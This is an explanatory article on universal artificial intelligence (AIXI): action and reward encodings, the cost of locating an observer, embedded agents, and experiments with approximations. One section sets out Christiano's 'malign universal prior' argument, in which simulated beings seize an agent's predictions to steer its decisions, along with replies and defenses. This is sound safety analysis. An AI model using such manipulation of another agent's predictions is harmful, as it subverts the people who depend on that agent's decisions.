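n = 2 / (ε(1 − γ)³)

This bound holds for every environment and doesn't depend on the number of possible percepts, but it grows exponentially with the number of actions. A sharper camera, for example, adds no states unless the extra detail changes the actions' values.

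Binarisation leaves only two values to list at each step, so the exponent falls from |A| to 2. The bins have to be finer because of the longer horizon, and their number grows roughly with d³. Squaring it gives a bound on the number of states that grows with d⁶, where d is about log₂|A|:

4(d + 1 − γ)⁶ / (γ²ε²(1 − γ)⁶)

*Reducing Planning Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Abstractions* (Majeed and Hutter, 2021) merges histories into fewer states. It labels each history with the bin its best value falls in, its best action and the set of all its nearly best actions. Hutter had hoped to use only the first two labels, but Jan Leike found a counterexample. Merging histories introduces small errors in the values, which can make the agent prefer an action that is terrible after some of the merged histories. The third label prevents this but multiplies the bound on the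 number of states by 2^(|A|−1). Binarising the actions reduces that factor to 2, and the bound then grows with d³.

The table gives the four bounds for γ = 0.9, where the highest possible value is 10, and a tolerated loss of 1.

| Bound on the number of states | 4 actions | 1,024 actions | 2^65536 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 rule | 1.6 × 10^13 | about 10^3380 | a number with about 10^19729 digits |
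| 2014 rule, binarised | 4.2 × 10^8 | 5.2 × 10^12 | 3.9 × 10^35 |
| 2021 rule | 118,000 | about 10^314 | a number with about 10^19728 digits |
| 2021 rule, binarised | 165,000 | 18 million | 5.0 × 10^18 |

Binarisation makes the newer bound slightly worse when there are four actions, but with a monitor-sized output space it reduces the bound from a number too large to write down to one that is still very large.

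These bounds have limited practical use. They show that a suitable rule for merging histories exists, but building it by this method requires the optimal values, which the agent is trying to find. Hutter has outlined an algorithm for learning such a rule. The bounds also grow quickly as the discount factor approaches 1 or the tolerated loss shrinks. For 1,024 actions, a discount factor of 0.99 and a tolerated loss of 1 per cent of the highest value, the tightest of the four bounds is 17 billion states.

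It is also unclear whether binarisation is needed, because the merging of the binarised histories also applies to the original ones. Majeed and Hutter suspect that a logarithmic bound can be proved directly, but they left the question open in both papers.

### Codes that follow an action model

Plain binarisation gives every action a code of the same length. Catt, Hutter and Veness (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Information-Theoretic Actuation*, propose giving likely actions shorter codes. An action model ρ assigns a probability to each action in the agent's current situation. A language model trained on records of good play could serve as ρ.

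An arithmetic decoder turns the agent's bits into actions. It divides the interval from 0 to 1 into one segment per action, each as wide as that action's probability. Each bit halves the current interval, with 0 keeping the left half and 1 the right. When the interval lies entirely within one segment, the decoder outputs that segment's action. If four actions have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, their codes are 0, 10, 110 and 111. In general, an action of probability p takes about log₂(1/p) bits. A uniform model makes all the segments equally wide, which gives plain binarisation.

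Actions can also be strings of letters, such as chess moves in standard notation. The decoder then runs until it produces an end marker, and only then sends the move to the environment. Catt and colleagues prove that every policy for choosing bits has the same value as a corresponding policy for choosing actions. A Markov environment stays Markov if the state includes the bits sent since the last action.

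They illustrate the code with a model trained on nine megabytes of grandmaster games. Both continuations start from the Ruy Lopez, a common opening in which White's bishop has just attacked a black knight. In one, Black challenges the bishop with a pawn (a6), the bishop retreats, Black brings out the other knight and White castles. In the other, Black puts a knight on the edge of the board (Nh6), White moves the king and loses the right to castle, Black puts the queen where a knight can take it, and White also puts a knight on the edge.

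| Moves decoded so far | Standard continuation (bits) | Poor continuation (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 15 |
| 2 | 5 | 25 |
| 3 | 6 | 35 |
| 4 | 10 | 40 |

Black has 30 legal moves in this position, so a uniform model would use about five bits to encode each one. The trained model uses three fewer bits for a6 and ten more for Nh6.

An agent that chooses its bits by flipping coins picks each action with about the probability ρ assigns to that action. It plays a6 in about one game in four and Nh6 in about one in 33,000, so it follows plausible openings before it learns anything from rewards. The output code therefore contains prior knowledge that the designer would otherwise have to put into the agent's beliefs or its first observations.

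This can make a hard search easy. In Hutter's example, only one action of 1,000 bits is rewarded, and random search takes about 2^1000 attempts to find it, even with plain binarisation. But if the model has learned enough from earlier data to give that action a probability of 1 in 1,000, random bits will find it after about 1,000 attempts. Planning can also look further ahead, since a search ten bits deep reaches all four moves of the standard continuation, compared with two under the uniform code.

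Codes of different lengths complicate discounting. When one action takes two bits and another takes 15, no single factor can replace γ^(1/d), and the correct factor would depend on the history. Catt and colleagues avoid this problem by summing undiscounted rewards over a fixed number of completed actions.

Their method also gives very different tasks a shared interface. Suppose a designer mixes K action models, one for each task, with equal starting weights. By the same argument as for mixtures of predictors, the code for a whole history is at most log₂K bits longer under the mixture than under the best model, or about ten bits for 1,000 tasks. Updating the weights on the history identifies the task the agent faces. An agent that plays both chess and a text adventure then needs only the outputs 0 and 1, much as Hutter's remark suggests, but the action model must contain knowledge of both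 games.

### When the model rates the best action as unlikely

Suppose Nh6 were the winning move. The equivalence result still holds, so some policy sends the move's 15 bits and wins. But an agent that explores with random bits would try Nh6 about once in 33,000 visits to the position, compared with once in 30 under the uniform code. A search ten bits deep would never reach it. If the model gave Nh6 a probability of exactly zero, the move would have no code, and the agent could never learn to play it, no matter how much experience it had.

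This agent may fail to try Nh6, but it need not expect the move to be disastrous, as an agent with the dogmatic prior does. After one success, it can learn to send those 15 bits more often.

A designer can limit the damage by mixing the model with a uniform one, provided their shares stay fixed. If each has a share of one half in every turn, Nh6 has a probability of at least 1/60 and takes about six bits to encode, while a6 takes just under three bits instead of two. In the Bayesian mixture of Catt and colleagues, however, the shares depend on how well each model has predicted. After 20 moves to which the trained model gave eight times the uniform probability, the uniform model's relative weight has fallen by a factor of 2^60, and Nh6 takes about 15 bits again. The guarantee of log₂K covers only the total length of the code, so short codes for 20 ordinary moves can offset a very long code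 for another move.

Catt and colleagues also prove that pretraining does no permanent harm to a consistent learning method, meaning one that converges on the truth as data accumulate. Such a method still converges if it starts with extra data that are possible under the true distribution. However, the proof does not limit how long convergence takes, so pretraining could still slow learning by a factor of a thousand.

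Their paper contains no learning experiments, and the chess table measures code lengths, not playing strength. *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Catt, 2022) later combined the decoder with a method that estimates values by compressing past experience. Under some technical conditions, the estimates converge to the true values even though the agent acts one bit at a time. Catt also argues that a pretrained model alone does not make a good agent, because it neither plans nor learns from the rewards it receives.

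### Rewards of a single bit

Catt also asks in the thesis whether rewards can be limited to 0 and 1 as well. A simple method is to scale rewards to lie between 0 and 1, then replace each reward r with a weighted coin flip that gives 1 with probability r and 0 otherwise. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (January 2026) applies this method to the total return of an episode, and points out that maximizing the chance of a 1 is then the same as maximizing the expected return.

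For example, one lever always gives a reward of 0.6 and another always gives 0.5. After the rewards are recoded to one bit, the first lever gives 1 on 60 per cent of pulls and the second on 50 per cent, and both give 0 otherwise. Every fixed way of choosing between the levers has the same expected reward as before, so the first is still best, but the agent needs more pulls to learn this. With the original rewards, one pull of each lever is enough if the agent knows that each lever's reward never varies. With one-bit rewards, it needs about 200 pulls of each before the expected gap is twice its standard error.

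Catt proves that one-bit rewards can preserve values exactly if what happens next depends on past rewards only through the actions and observations. This condition holds in Markov environments and in partially observable ones, where a hidden state drives events. The theorem also requires a policy that ignores past rewards. The best policy for a known environment of this kind can ignore them, but an agent still learning about the levers cannot.

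For learning agents, Catt proves that the Bayesian mixture over all environments with one-bit rewards has the dominance property, and so does the mixture obtained by converting the rewards in the original mixture. A Bayesian agent therefore learns to predict one-bit rewards as reliably as any others. Similar proofs cover binary actions. In the thesis abstract, Catt makes the stronger claim that the choice of reward space has no effect on an agent's performance in the limit. That claim is too broad, because good predictions don't guarantee good exploration, and because Catt's own counterexample shows that one bit can be too little.

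### When one bit is too little

In the counterexample, the observation is always the same and the first reward is 0, 1/2 or 1. The first reward determines the average later reward, which is 1, 2/3 or 1/3 respectively. With a discount factor of 0.9, the three futures have values of 10, 6.67 and 3.33. If the agent's record keeps only one bit of the first reward, at least two of the three cases produce the same record, so no function of that record can give the correct value in all three cases.

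The agent's actions don't matter in this example, so it loses only an accurate estimate, but a small change to the example would make it lose reward. Suppose the first reward is 0, 1/2 or 1 with equal probability, its value shows which of three levers is safe, and pulling a wrong lever ends all future reward. An agent that sees the full reward always chooses correctly. If a threshold turns both 1/2 and 1 into 1, the agent knows the safe lever in one case and has to guess between two levers in the other two, so it chooses correctly with probability 2/3. Using a coin flip to recode 1/2 as 0 or 1 gives the same probability. Repeating the original reward in the observation would avoid the loss, but the agent would then receive more than one bit.

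Replacing a reward with a threshold loses more than replacing it with a coin flip, because the threshold also changes the average reward. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, from September 2026, measures this loss on a task in which a model draws a box around an object in a photograph. The original reward is the overlap between the drawn box and the correct one, from 0 to 1. The paper compares training on this reward with training on a single bit that shows whether the overlap exceeded 0.5 in one version, or 0.75 in another.

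When a box needed an overlap of only 0.5 to count as correct, all versions succeeded on about 78 per cent of images. When the required overlap was higher than the threshold used for their rewards, the versions with one-bit rewards did worse, and more attempts per image didn't help. A box with an overlap of 0.76 and one with 0.99 both earn a 1, so improving the first wouldn't increase the agent's reward. If the bit had instead been drawn at random, with a higher chance of a 1 for greater overlap, the better box would still have earned more on average. The versions with one-bit rewards also used a different training method, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rewards, but giving equal rewards to all boxes above the threshold would explain where they fell behind.

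One-bit rewards can also leave many policies tied. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that, in a task with several valid answers, a policy that always repeats one of them earns the same perfect score as a policy that varies its answers. Rewards of 0 and 1 alone give the training method no basis for preferring variety, so a designer who wants variety has to include it in the reward.

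Another option is to send each reward as several bits over several steps. This keeps all the information if there are enough bits, but the agent adds up the bits as if each were a separate reward. It can therefore rank a reward of 3, coded as 011, above a reward of 4, coded as 100, because 011 contains more ones. A constant discount factor of 1/2 or less would restore the correct order, but a reward ten turns away would then count for less than a thousandth of an immediate one, even if each reward took only one step. Catt instead halves the weight from bit to bit within each reward and raises it again for the next reward. Values then match the original ones, provided the agent's policy ignores the extra steps.

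### What a designer gains or loses by recoding

The table compares the three main recodings in a Markov environment.

| | Action codes of equal length | Action codes from a model ρ | One-bit rewards by coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best attainable value | Unchanged | Unchanged if every action has a code | Unchanged |
| Steps needed to plan one action | log₂\|A\| | About log₂(1/ρ(a)) for action a | One |
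| Number of states before merging | Up to \|A\| − 1 times as many | One for each state and unfinished code | Unchanged |
| Chance that random choices produce action a | 1/\|A\| | About ρ(a) | Unchanged |
| Experience needed to compare two actions | Depends on the code | Depends on the model | Usually more |

So Hutter's remark is right about what an agent can achieve in principle, but the choice of code can greatly change how hard it is to achieve. In the strict version of tic-tac-toe on a monitor, random bits under plain binarisation have almost no chance of producing one of the nine legal images. But if an action model trained on drawings of noughts and crosses gives each legal image a probability of 2^(−20), each legal move takes about 20 bits to encode. Random bits then produce a legal move after about 117,000 attempts on average, or 32 hours at one attempt per second.

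## Whether the agent's place in the world changes the prior

A camera's pictures depend on the world and on where the camera is, which way it points and how it turns light into bits. A program that predicts the pictures by simulating a world therefore needs the laws of that world and instructions for finding the camera and encoding what it records. Both add to the program's length, so both affect its weight under the universal prior.

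### The cost of locating an observer

Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, treats the two parts as separate programs. Program q generates a whole universe from its laws and starting conditions. Program s takes that universe as input and prints what one observer sees in it. Among all pairs that reproduce the observations so far, Hutter selects the pair with the smallest

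Length(q) + Length(s)

AIXI's formula does not divide programs this way, but any program that predicts percepts by simulating a universe has to do both jobs.

Without the second length, a useless theory of everything would rank as the best. Suppose a program prints the whole numbers in binary, in order: 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on. The program is tiny, and its output contains every finite string of bits, including any digital record of our universe. But finding a particular string in that output takes an address about as long as the string itself.

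A program that runs all possible programs in turn generates every computable universe, including ours if ours is computable. An observer cannot use it to make predictions without specifying which universe is theirs, and that takes as many bits as writing down that universe's laws directly.

Hutter guesses that ten pages of code, or 160,000 bits, could simulate known physics, and that the shortest program might be only a tenth as long. To locate a person, he numbers the roughly 3 × 10^22 stars that have ever existed (75 bits), the eight planets (3 bits) and seven billion people (33 bits). The table adds three invented figures: 5,000 bits for how the observer's senses encode the scene, 100 bits for the program that counts, and 1,000 bits for the one that runs all programs. The example is a deterministic world in which the observer's record so far is a billion bits long.

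| Program q | Length of q | Length of s | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prints all whole numbers | 100 | 1,000,000,000 | 1,000,000,100 |
| Runs every program | 1,000 | 165,111 | 166,111 |
| Simulates known physics | 160,000 | 5,111 | 165,111 |

The program that generates every universe is slightly longer in total than ordinary physics, because the part that specifies the location contains all of physics. The 111 bits that specify the star, planet and person are less than 0.1 per cent of the total. Hutter concludes that science was right to move humans from the center of the universe to a random place in it, since the better predictions far outweigh the extra bits needed to specify that place. If the laws involve chance, he adds the bits needed to record the random outcomes. The number of these bits is the same for all theories that assign the outcomes the same odds.

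### How a new sensor can change the leading hypothesis

Hutter compares two models of the planets using the astronomical tables available in 1600, which describe the sky as seen from Earth. An Earth-centered model gives these positions almost directly, while a Sun-centered one also needs a change of coordinates. If both models fit the tables perfectly, the Sun-centered one is favored only if its laws are shorter by more than the length of that conversion.

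Suppose the Earth-centered laws take 2,300 bits and the Sun-centered laws 2,000. Reading positions in a model's own coordinates takes 100 bits, and converting them takes another 500.

| Model | Total for tables made from Earth | Total for tables made from the Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Earth at the center | 2,400 | 2,900 |
| Sun at the center | 2,600 | 2,100 |

The Earth-centered model has 2^200 times the weight of its rival when the tables are recorded from Earth. If they are recorded from the Sun instead, the rival has 2^800 times the weight of the Earth-centered model, although neither model's laws have changed.

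As with other changes of format, a translation of c bits shifts each hypothesis's total by at most about c, so the gap between two hypotheses changes by at most 2c. Here c is 500, and the gap changes by the maximum, 1,000 bits. This limit does not apply to a switch from a camera to a microphone, because no translation connects their records.

A theory can also lose its lead as more data comes in. Hutter counts the bits needed to correct a theory's errors as part of its total length. If the Earth-centered model needs one more bit of correction per night than its rival, its lead of 200 bits disappears after 200 nights.

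The physicist Markus Müller rejects the idea that an observer has a location beyond their current state. In McQueen and Müller (2026), *Realism about the external world*, he debates this with the philosopher Kelvin McQueen, who believes in an external physical world. For Müller, an observer is a string of bits x, the chance that the next bit is b is M(xb)/M(x), and the shared physical world is a pattern that emerges from these chances.

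Müller applies this to the puzzle of Boltzmann brains. A vast universe could produce countless copies of an observer's brain by random fluctuation, so the observer might wonder whether they are one of them. The formula in Müller's theory does not include the number of copies. For an agent that uses M, however, location still adds to program length, because a program that simulates a universe must also locate x in it.

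### Christiano's argument

In 2016 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that the locating part could let strangers control an agent's predictions. Others have since called this the argument that the universal prior is "malign". It has six steps:

1. Some very short programs simulate rich universes.
2. Given enough time, some of these universes produce intelligent beings. The universal prior does not penalize long running times.
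3. Some of the beings want to influence other universes and realize that agents there may use the universal prior to make important decisions.
4. A program that simulates the beings' universe reads its output from somewhere in that universe. The beings work out which places have the shortest descriptions and take control of them.
5. There they write an accurate prediction of what some agent elsewhere will observe. The program that contains them therefore stays consistent with the agent's history and keeps its weight.
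6. Just before an important decision, they change the output in order to change what the agent does.

The switch in the last step adds little to the program's length because the beings come up with the plan, so the program's text doesn't have to include it. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) gives the example of someone on Earth who controls whether there is a cubic meter of iron on the Moon. That person would control the output of every program that simulates our universe and reports whether the iron is there.

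Xu estimates that specifying a universe with intelligent beings might take only about 16 bytes. He bases this on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. He allows 4 bytes for the rules, 8 for a starting pattern and 2 for reading a cell, then rounds up. He guesses that it takes at least a megabyte to specify that an agent is using a particular version of the universal prior for an important decision. The comparison is inconclusive because the beings must also reproduce the agent's observations, and their program stays short only if they can calculate which agents to imitate.

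The beings can also be selective. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a reference machine that suits them, and that one decision in a thousand is important. By targeting only the important decisions in those universes, they gain 30 to 40 bits over a program that treats every case alike.

These gains are small compared with the effect of the reference machine. A program for the Game of Life takes from 6 to 96 bytes, depending on the programming language. This 720-bit difference changes the weight by a factor of about 10^217. Xu answers that the beings can concentrate on agents whose machine gives the beings a short program, so an agent's exposure depends on a choice of machine that its designer may have considered harmless.

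### Comparing the two addresses

In *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, Wyeth (2025) quotes Wei Dai, who simplified the comparison by giving both universes the same laws of physics. One universe contains the real agent, and the other contains a civilization that runs a trillion simulations of it. The two hypotheses then differ only in their starting conditions and in the agent's address. Dai argues that if each simulation is about as easy to specify as the real agent, the simulations together far outweigh it.

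However, if the starting conditions are equally complex, even a large number of simulations outweighs the real agent only when the group takes fewer bits to find than the agent does. Suppose the real agent's address takes 200 bits, finding the group takes 150, and picking out one of the trillion simulations takes another 40. Each simulation then has a weight of 2^(−190), and together they have 2^(−150), which is 2^50 times the weight of the real agent. If finding the group takes 250 bits instead, the simulations' combined weight is smaller than the real agent's by the same factor.

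Cole Wyeth was skeptical of the argument but now thinks the simulators have one real advantage. Because they care about decision makers, their universe already separates planets with intelligent life from stars and dust clouds. A program that simulates only the real universe needs additional bits to make that separation and to specify that the observations come from a robot's sensor. Wyeth is unsure whether these bits outnumber the extra bits needed to specify the simulators' universe.

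### The main replies

Michael Cohen objects in *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like* (2021) that the beings can't observe the rule that produces the output. If the program has 80 output instructions with three options each, there are 3^80, or about 10^38, possible rules. Nothing inside the simulated universe favors any of them, so even intelligent beings could only guess.

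Christiano replies that the beings can prepare for many rules at once. They might write their message in the positions of giant clumps of matter, in the highest-energy events in the universe and in a quadrillion cameras. Even an attempt they make with a probability of 1 per cent puts them at a disadvantage of only seven bits. Most output rules produce nothing useful, but he argues that this is also true for the honest hypothesis, since hardly any rule reads out one particular camera on Earth. He grants that the camera has the advantage of existing earlier, when the universe contains fewer other things to read.

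*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (nostalgebraist, 2024) raises a different objection. No program can compute the universal prior, so beings inside a program can't simulate anyone who uses it exactly. They can simulate agents that use a practical approximation, but that approximation would probably favor fast programs. A program that simulates a whole universe to produce a few bits is extremely slow, so the beings would have little influence on the agents they can simulate.

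The beings face a further difficulty if they simulate an agent whose predictor runs their own program. Their universe contains this simulation along with everything else, so the copy of their program inside it runs more slowly than the original. By the time the copy reaches the moment when the predictor reads their output, the beings may already have passed that moment.

One commenter answered that the beings need only a rough understanding of the agent. An expert who advises a government can guess how it chooses between experts without building a copy of the government. The blogger agreed that partial knowledge might be enough, but pointed out that nobody had shown this. This is a serious gap in the argument, since the beings need to predict the agent's observations accurately for a long time before they can mislead it.

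Xu considers two defenses. A designer could penalize slow programs, although a fast program might still find and run another program that has its own goals. A designer could also use precise historical data to choose the reference machine, so that only beings who had simulated that history in detail would know which machine to target.

The bound on prediction errors limits how often the beings can succeed. If their programs together have 2^50 times the weight of the honest one, the agent's total loss exceeds that of the honest program by at most about 50 bits. Five forecasts that each gave the true outcome a one-in-a-thousand chance would reach that limit. This is a small loss for a predictor, but it could be fatal for an agent that faces a decision it can't undo.

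### Probabilities and stakes

Matolcsi (2024) argues in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* that the universal prior is not essential to the problem. He imagines a machine that advises humanity on whether to fight a war with aliens. The machine reasons that simulators would create many copies of such a moment, so it is probably in a simulation. It then predicts what the simulators would show it after each choice, so its advice serves their aims.

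Matolcsi's remedy is to weight probabilities by what is at stake. Suppose the machine assigns a 99.9 per cent probability to being in a simulation, but the decision matters a million times more in the real world. The real world then contributes 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 to the expected stakes and the simulation contributes about 1, so the machine should advise as if the situation were real. AIXI in its usual form can't use this remedy, because it maximizes the rewards in its percepts, and a reward of 1 counts the same whether it comes from the real world or a simulation.

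The argument was still unresolved in 2026. *Malign Prior Arguments*, an index of the debate last edited in February 2026, lists ten posts, the newest by Wyeth from April 2025. Wyeth now finds no obvious logical flaw in Christiano's argument, but he lists many conditions it depends on. The simulators' universe must be simple and have ample computing power, and it must produce life early enough that specifying the time takes few bits. Its inhabitants must also care a great deal about influencing other universes. He guesses that the prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice.'"

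The answer depends on lengths that nobody has calculated. The argument therefore identifies a possible failure of the universal prior but doesn't show that it occurs on any ordinary reference machine.

### An agent outside its own world

In her review of Xu's post, the researcher Vanessa Kosoy argues that the danger arises because the agent's hypotheses refer directly to its own inputs, which she considers a more basic cause than the universal prior. Each hypothesis therefore needs rules that connect a world to those inputs, and beings who arrange for those rules to be short gain an advantage. Kosoy expects this to happen with any sufficiently powerful agent of this kind, even one with limited computation.

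AIXI's separation from its world causes other problems. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches a screen and presses buttons but does not believe that the game is simulating them. AIXI assumes that nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy, but a robot's policy runs on hardware that can overheat or break.

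The simplest repair is to apply the universal prior M to the whole history, including actions. The resulting agent, which Wyeth and Hutter call "joint AIXI", treats its own actions as evidence about the world. Suppose two hypotheses start with equal weight, and one gives the agent a 90 per cent chance of pressing button A while the other gives it 10 per cent. If the agent presses A, the first hypothesis's weight rises to 90 per cent before any percept arrives. In ordinary AIXI, the press alone would leave the two weights equal.

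Wyeth and Hutter prove that this repair can fail in a simple environment where each percept copies the latest action. For some action sequences, the probability that joint AIXI assigns to the percepts so far shrinks to zero. Under ordinary AIXI's prior, dominance keeps that probability above a fixed positive number.

The failure comes from the small share of probability that M leaves unassigned. Rescaling M to remove that gap lets the predictor learn the copying rule. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the rescaled predictor learns any deterministic environment in the class, whatever actions the agent takes. They don't know whether this extends to environments that involve chance.

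The theorem shows that the joint prior lacks a guarantee, but it doesn't show that joint AIXI would act badly. The damaging action sequences are uncomputable, and the agent may never choose one. Wyeth and Hutter assume the worst case because they have no useful guarantee about what the agent will do. AIXI is harder to compute than the environments it considers, so its hypotheses don't include its own behavior.

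### Universes that contain the agent

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (November 2025), each of the agent's hypotheses describes a whole universe, including the agent's own policy and any other agents. The agent predicts its own actions as well as its percepts, and learns about itself in the same way it learns about everything else.

For this to work, the true universe must have a positive weight, a condition known as a grain of truth. This condition is hard to meet because an agent that considers all computable universes is not itself computable. The framework meets it with a reflective oracle, which answers questions about programs that may consult the oracle too. Where a definite answer would lead to a contradiction, the oracle can answer at random. Agents that use the oracle can include themselves and one another among their hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter consider an earlier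 version of AIXI that uses such an oracle to be an excellent approach, though it still assumes unlimited computation.

Placing the agent inside the universe also changes which universes are simple. Suppose two agents each have a 10,000-bit policy. Describing two unrelated policies takes 20,000 bits, while describing two copies of one policy takes 10,000 bits plus a short instruction to copy it. If the instruction takes 20 bits, a universe with two copies has 2^9980 times the weight of one with unrelated policies, other things being equal. The prior therefore leads an agent to expect others to resemble it until their behavior shows otherwise.

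This expectation can change the agent's best action. Suppose two agents each choose whether to cooperate. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the other gets 5. An agent that treats the other's choice as independent of its own does better by refusing, whatever the other does. But an embedded agent may believe there is a 90 per cent chance that the other will make the same choice as it does. It then expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from cooperating and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4 from refusing, so it cooperates.

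Hypotheses in the new framework still have to predict one particular agent's actions and percepts, so a program that simulates a large universe still needs extra code to specify where that agent is. Christiano's argument may therefore still apply, and Kosoy thinks a robust defense probably requires hypotheses that do not refer directly to the agent's own actions and observations.

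## What experiments with encodings and priors show

Nobody can run AIXI, so experimenters replace its mixture over all programs and its search through all futures with methods a computer can carry out. Their results depend on these replacements as well as on the theory.

### One agent, from a maze to Pac-Man

Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, built the first version of AIXI that could run on an ordinary workstation. It considers prediction suffix trees instead of all programs. To predict the next bit, the agent starts at the root of a tree and follows one branch for each bit of the history, beginning with the most recent, until it reaches a leaf, which holds a probability for the next bit.

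The agent uses context tree weighting to average over all trees up to a chosen depth. At each branching point, half the weight goes to the hypothesis that older bits don't matter and half to looking one bit further back, so simpler trees get more weight. Each leaf estimates its probabilities from counts, starting from Jeffreys' prior. There are 210 billion trees of depth six or less, and the agent used depths of 32 to 96. It doesn't need to list the trees, because each new bit changes only one path, so the computation per bit grows in proportion to the depth.

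To plan, the agent samples possible futures from its own predictions and spends more samples on actions that look promising. It looked two to twelve turns ahead. For each task, it first learned while taking many random actions, then played 5,000 turns without random actions.

| Task | Bits per action | Bits per observation | Bits per reward | Turns of learning | Average reward per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
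| Corridor of four cells | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5,000 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2 | 4 | 5 | 2,500 | 1.28 |
| Tiger behind one of two doors | 2 | 2 | 7 | 25,000 | 1.12 |
| Tiger, with a chair to leave first | 2 | 3 | 8 | 50,000 | 3.97 |
| Grid of 4 by 4 cells | 2 | 1 | 1 | 25,000 | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe, random opponent | 4 | 18 | 3 | 500,000 | 0.60 |
| Rock-paper-scissors, biased opponent | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10,000 | 0.25 |
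| Poker with three cards | 1 | 4 | 3 | 5,000,000 | 0.06 |
| Pac-Man with limited sight | 2 | 16 | 8 | Still improving | Best possible score unknown |

Veness and colleagues report optimal or nearly optimal play in the first eight tasks. In the poker game, the agent can average at most 1/18 (about 0.056) from its position, and its score matches this limit to two decimals.

The best possible average score in rock-paper-scissors is 0.25, which is what the agent scored. The opponent plays at random, except that after winning with rock it always plays rock again. The best strategy is to play scissors, which does as well as any other choice against random play, until it loses to rock, and then to play paper, which is certain to win. Scissors loses to rock one time in three, so on average one turn in four is a certain win.

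Pac-Man was much harder, with about 10^60 possible states. The agent learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts. It did not learn to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes moved erratically in long corridors with nothing in view.

The same design therefore learned nine different tasks without being told their rules. But the designers chose the depth of the trees, the planning distance and the rate of random actions separately for each task. AIXI needs no separate rule for exploration, but this agent couldn't plan far enough ahead to do without one. In tic-tac-toe, about 61 per cent of its actions were random after half a million turns.

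### What the encodings had already supplied

The agent had no built-in knowledge of ghosts, but its observations gave it much of that information. Each observation in Pac-Man has 16 bits. Four show which neighboring cells are walls, four show the directions in which a ghost is visible, and four show the directions in which food is visible. Three more show whether food is within two, three or four steps, and the last shows whether a power pill is active. If the agent received camera images instead, it would have to find the ghosts itself among thousands of pixels.

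Tic-tac-toe observations take 18 bits, two for each cell. The 15-bit board numbers would be shorter, but they would be harder to use in a tree that examines single bits. With two bits per cell, the tree can check a cell by examining two fixed positions.

In this task, the trees could use the 64 bits before the current percept, or about two and a half turns at 25 bits each. If each observation were a black-and-white image of 65,536 bits, 64 bits would cover less than a thousandth of the previous image. The agent would also need a separate tree for each bit of the image. Veness and colleagues say it would be unrealistic to expect their agent to cope with real images or sound.

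This limits how well the experiment tests Hutter's claim that interfaces are interchangeable in principle. AIXI can use a camera because its prior includes programs that draw pictures, but the tree agent's prior includes only those that a tree of limited depth can imitate. Changing the format can therefore make an environment impossible for this agent to learn, rather than adding a fixed number of bits to what it must learn.

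The paper also compares agents that read the same percepts in different ways. Active-LZ, a rival agent, treats each percept as a single symbol and has to go through every possible next symbol on each turn. Tic-tac-toe has 19,683 possible boards, too many for Active-LZ to go through in reasonable time, so it has no score on that task. Active-LZ learned much more slowly than the paper's own agent on the other tasks that both attempted. U-Tree, another rival, can examine individual bits and did well on most tasks. These results favor reading percepts bit by bit, but the three agents also learn and plan differently, so the encoding may not explain the whole gap.

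When an agent reads its input as one long stream of bits, a tree of limited depth may be too shallow to distinguish reward bits from observation bits. An earlier version of the agent used a single tree for all bits. The later version gives every position in the percept its own tree, so there is no ambiguity about which bit is being predicted. Its scores were no worse, and in some cases slightly better. This comparison is cleaner because the rest of the design stayed much the same, and it suggests that using a single tree lowered scores only slightly for percepts of at most 24 bits.

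### Networks trained on random programs

Context trees are a narrow set of hypotheses. *Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to get closer to the universal prior M by training neural networks on the outputs of random programs. One can sample from a limited version of M by generating a random program, running it for a fixed time and keeping its output. A network trained to predict these samples has the lowest average loss when its probabilities match those of the limited prior, so with unlimited samples, a large enough network and perfect training, it would reproduce that prior exactly.

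The programs used a language with seven instructions. Each program ran for up to 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells and printed at most 256 symbols from an alphabet of 17. The networks were of five types, including transformers, the basis of current language models, and LSTMs, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and update an internal memory. Each type came in three sizes, and the researchers trained three copies of each size. The largest transformer had six layers and a width of 256. Training took 500,000 steps with 128 sequences per step, or 64 million sequences in total.

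They first checked the method on data from random context trees, where the tree average described above is the best possible predictor. The largest transformer matched it and the largest LSTM came close, so networks can learn to predict like a mixture of many hypotheses.

Nobody can calculate the best possible loss on program outputs, so the researchers derived an upper limit on the loss of the universal predictor M. They based it on the length of the program behind each sequence, after removing instructions that had no effect. All the networks had a lower loss than this limit, and the larger ones did best. But the limit is loose, so beating it does not show that a network was close to M.

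The networks also transferred some of what they had learned. When networks trained only on program outputs were tested on 15 tasks such as reversing a string, adding binary numbers and sorting, the transformers showed a small gain in accuracy. LSTMs trained the same way gained most on the data from context trees.

But when Grau-Moya and colleagues tested the transformers on sequences of 1,024 symbols, the transformers' predictions deteriorated rapidly after symbol 256, where the training sequences had ended. Their errors were often ten times those of the other networks. So the transformers had not learned to keep their total error bounded, which M does.

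Sampling was also inefficient, because only about 0.02 per cent of random programs printed anything irregular. The researchers fitted a simple model to the programs that did and sampled new ones from it, which raised the share to 2.5 per cent. They proved that the reweighted prior is still universal, as with the biased coin in Sterkenburg's argument. They had not yet trained the published networks on the improved samples.

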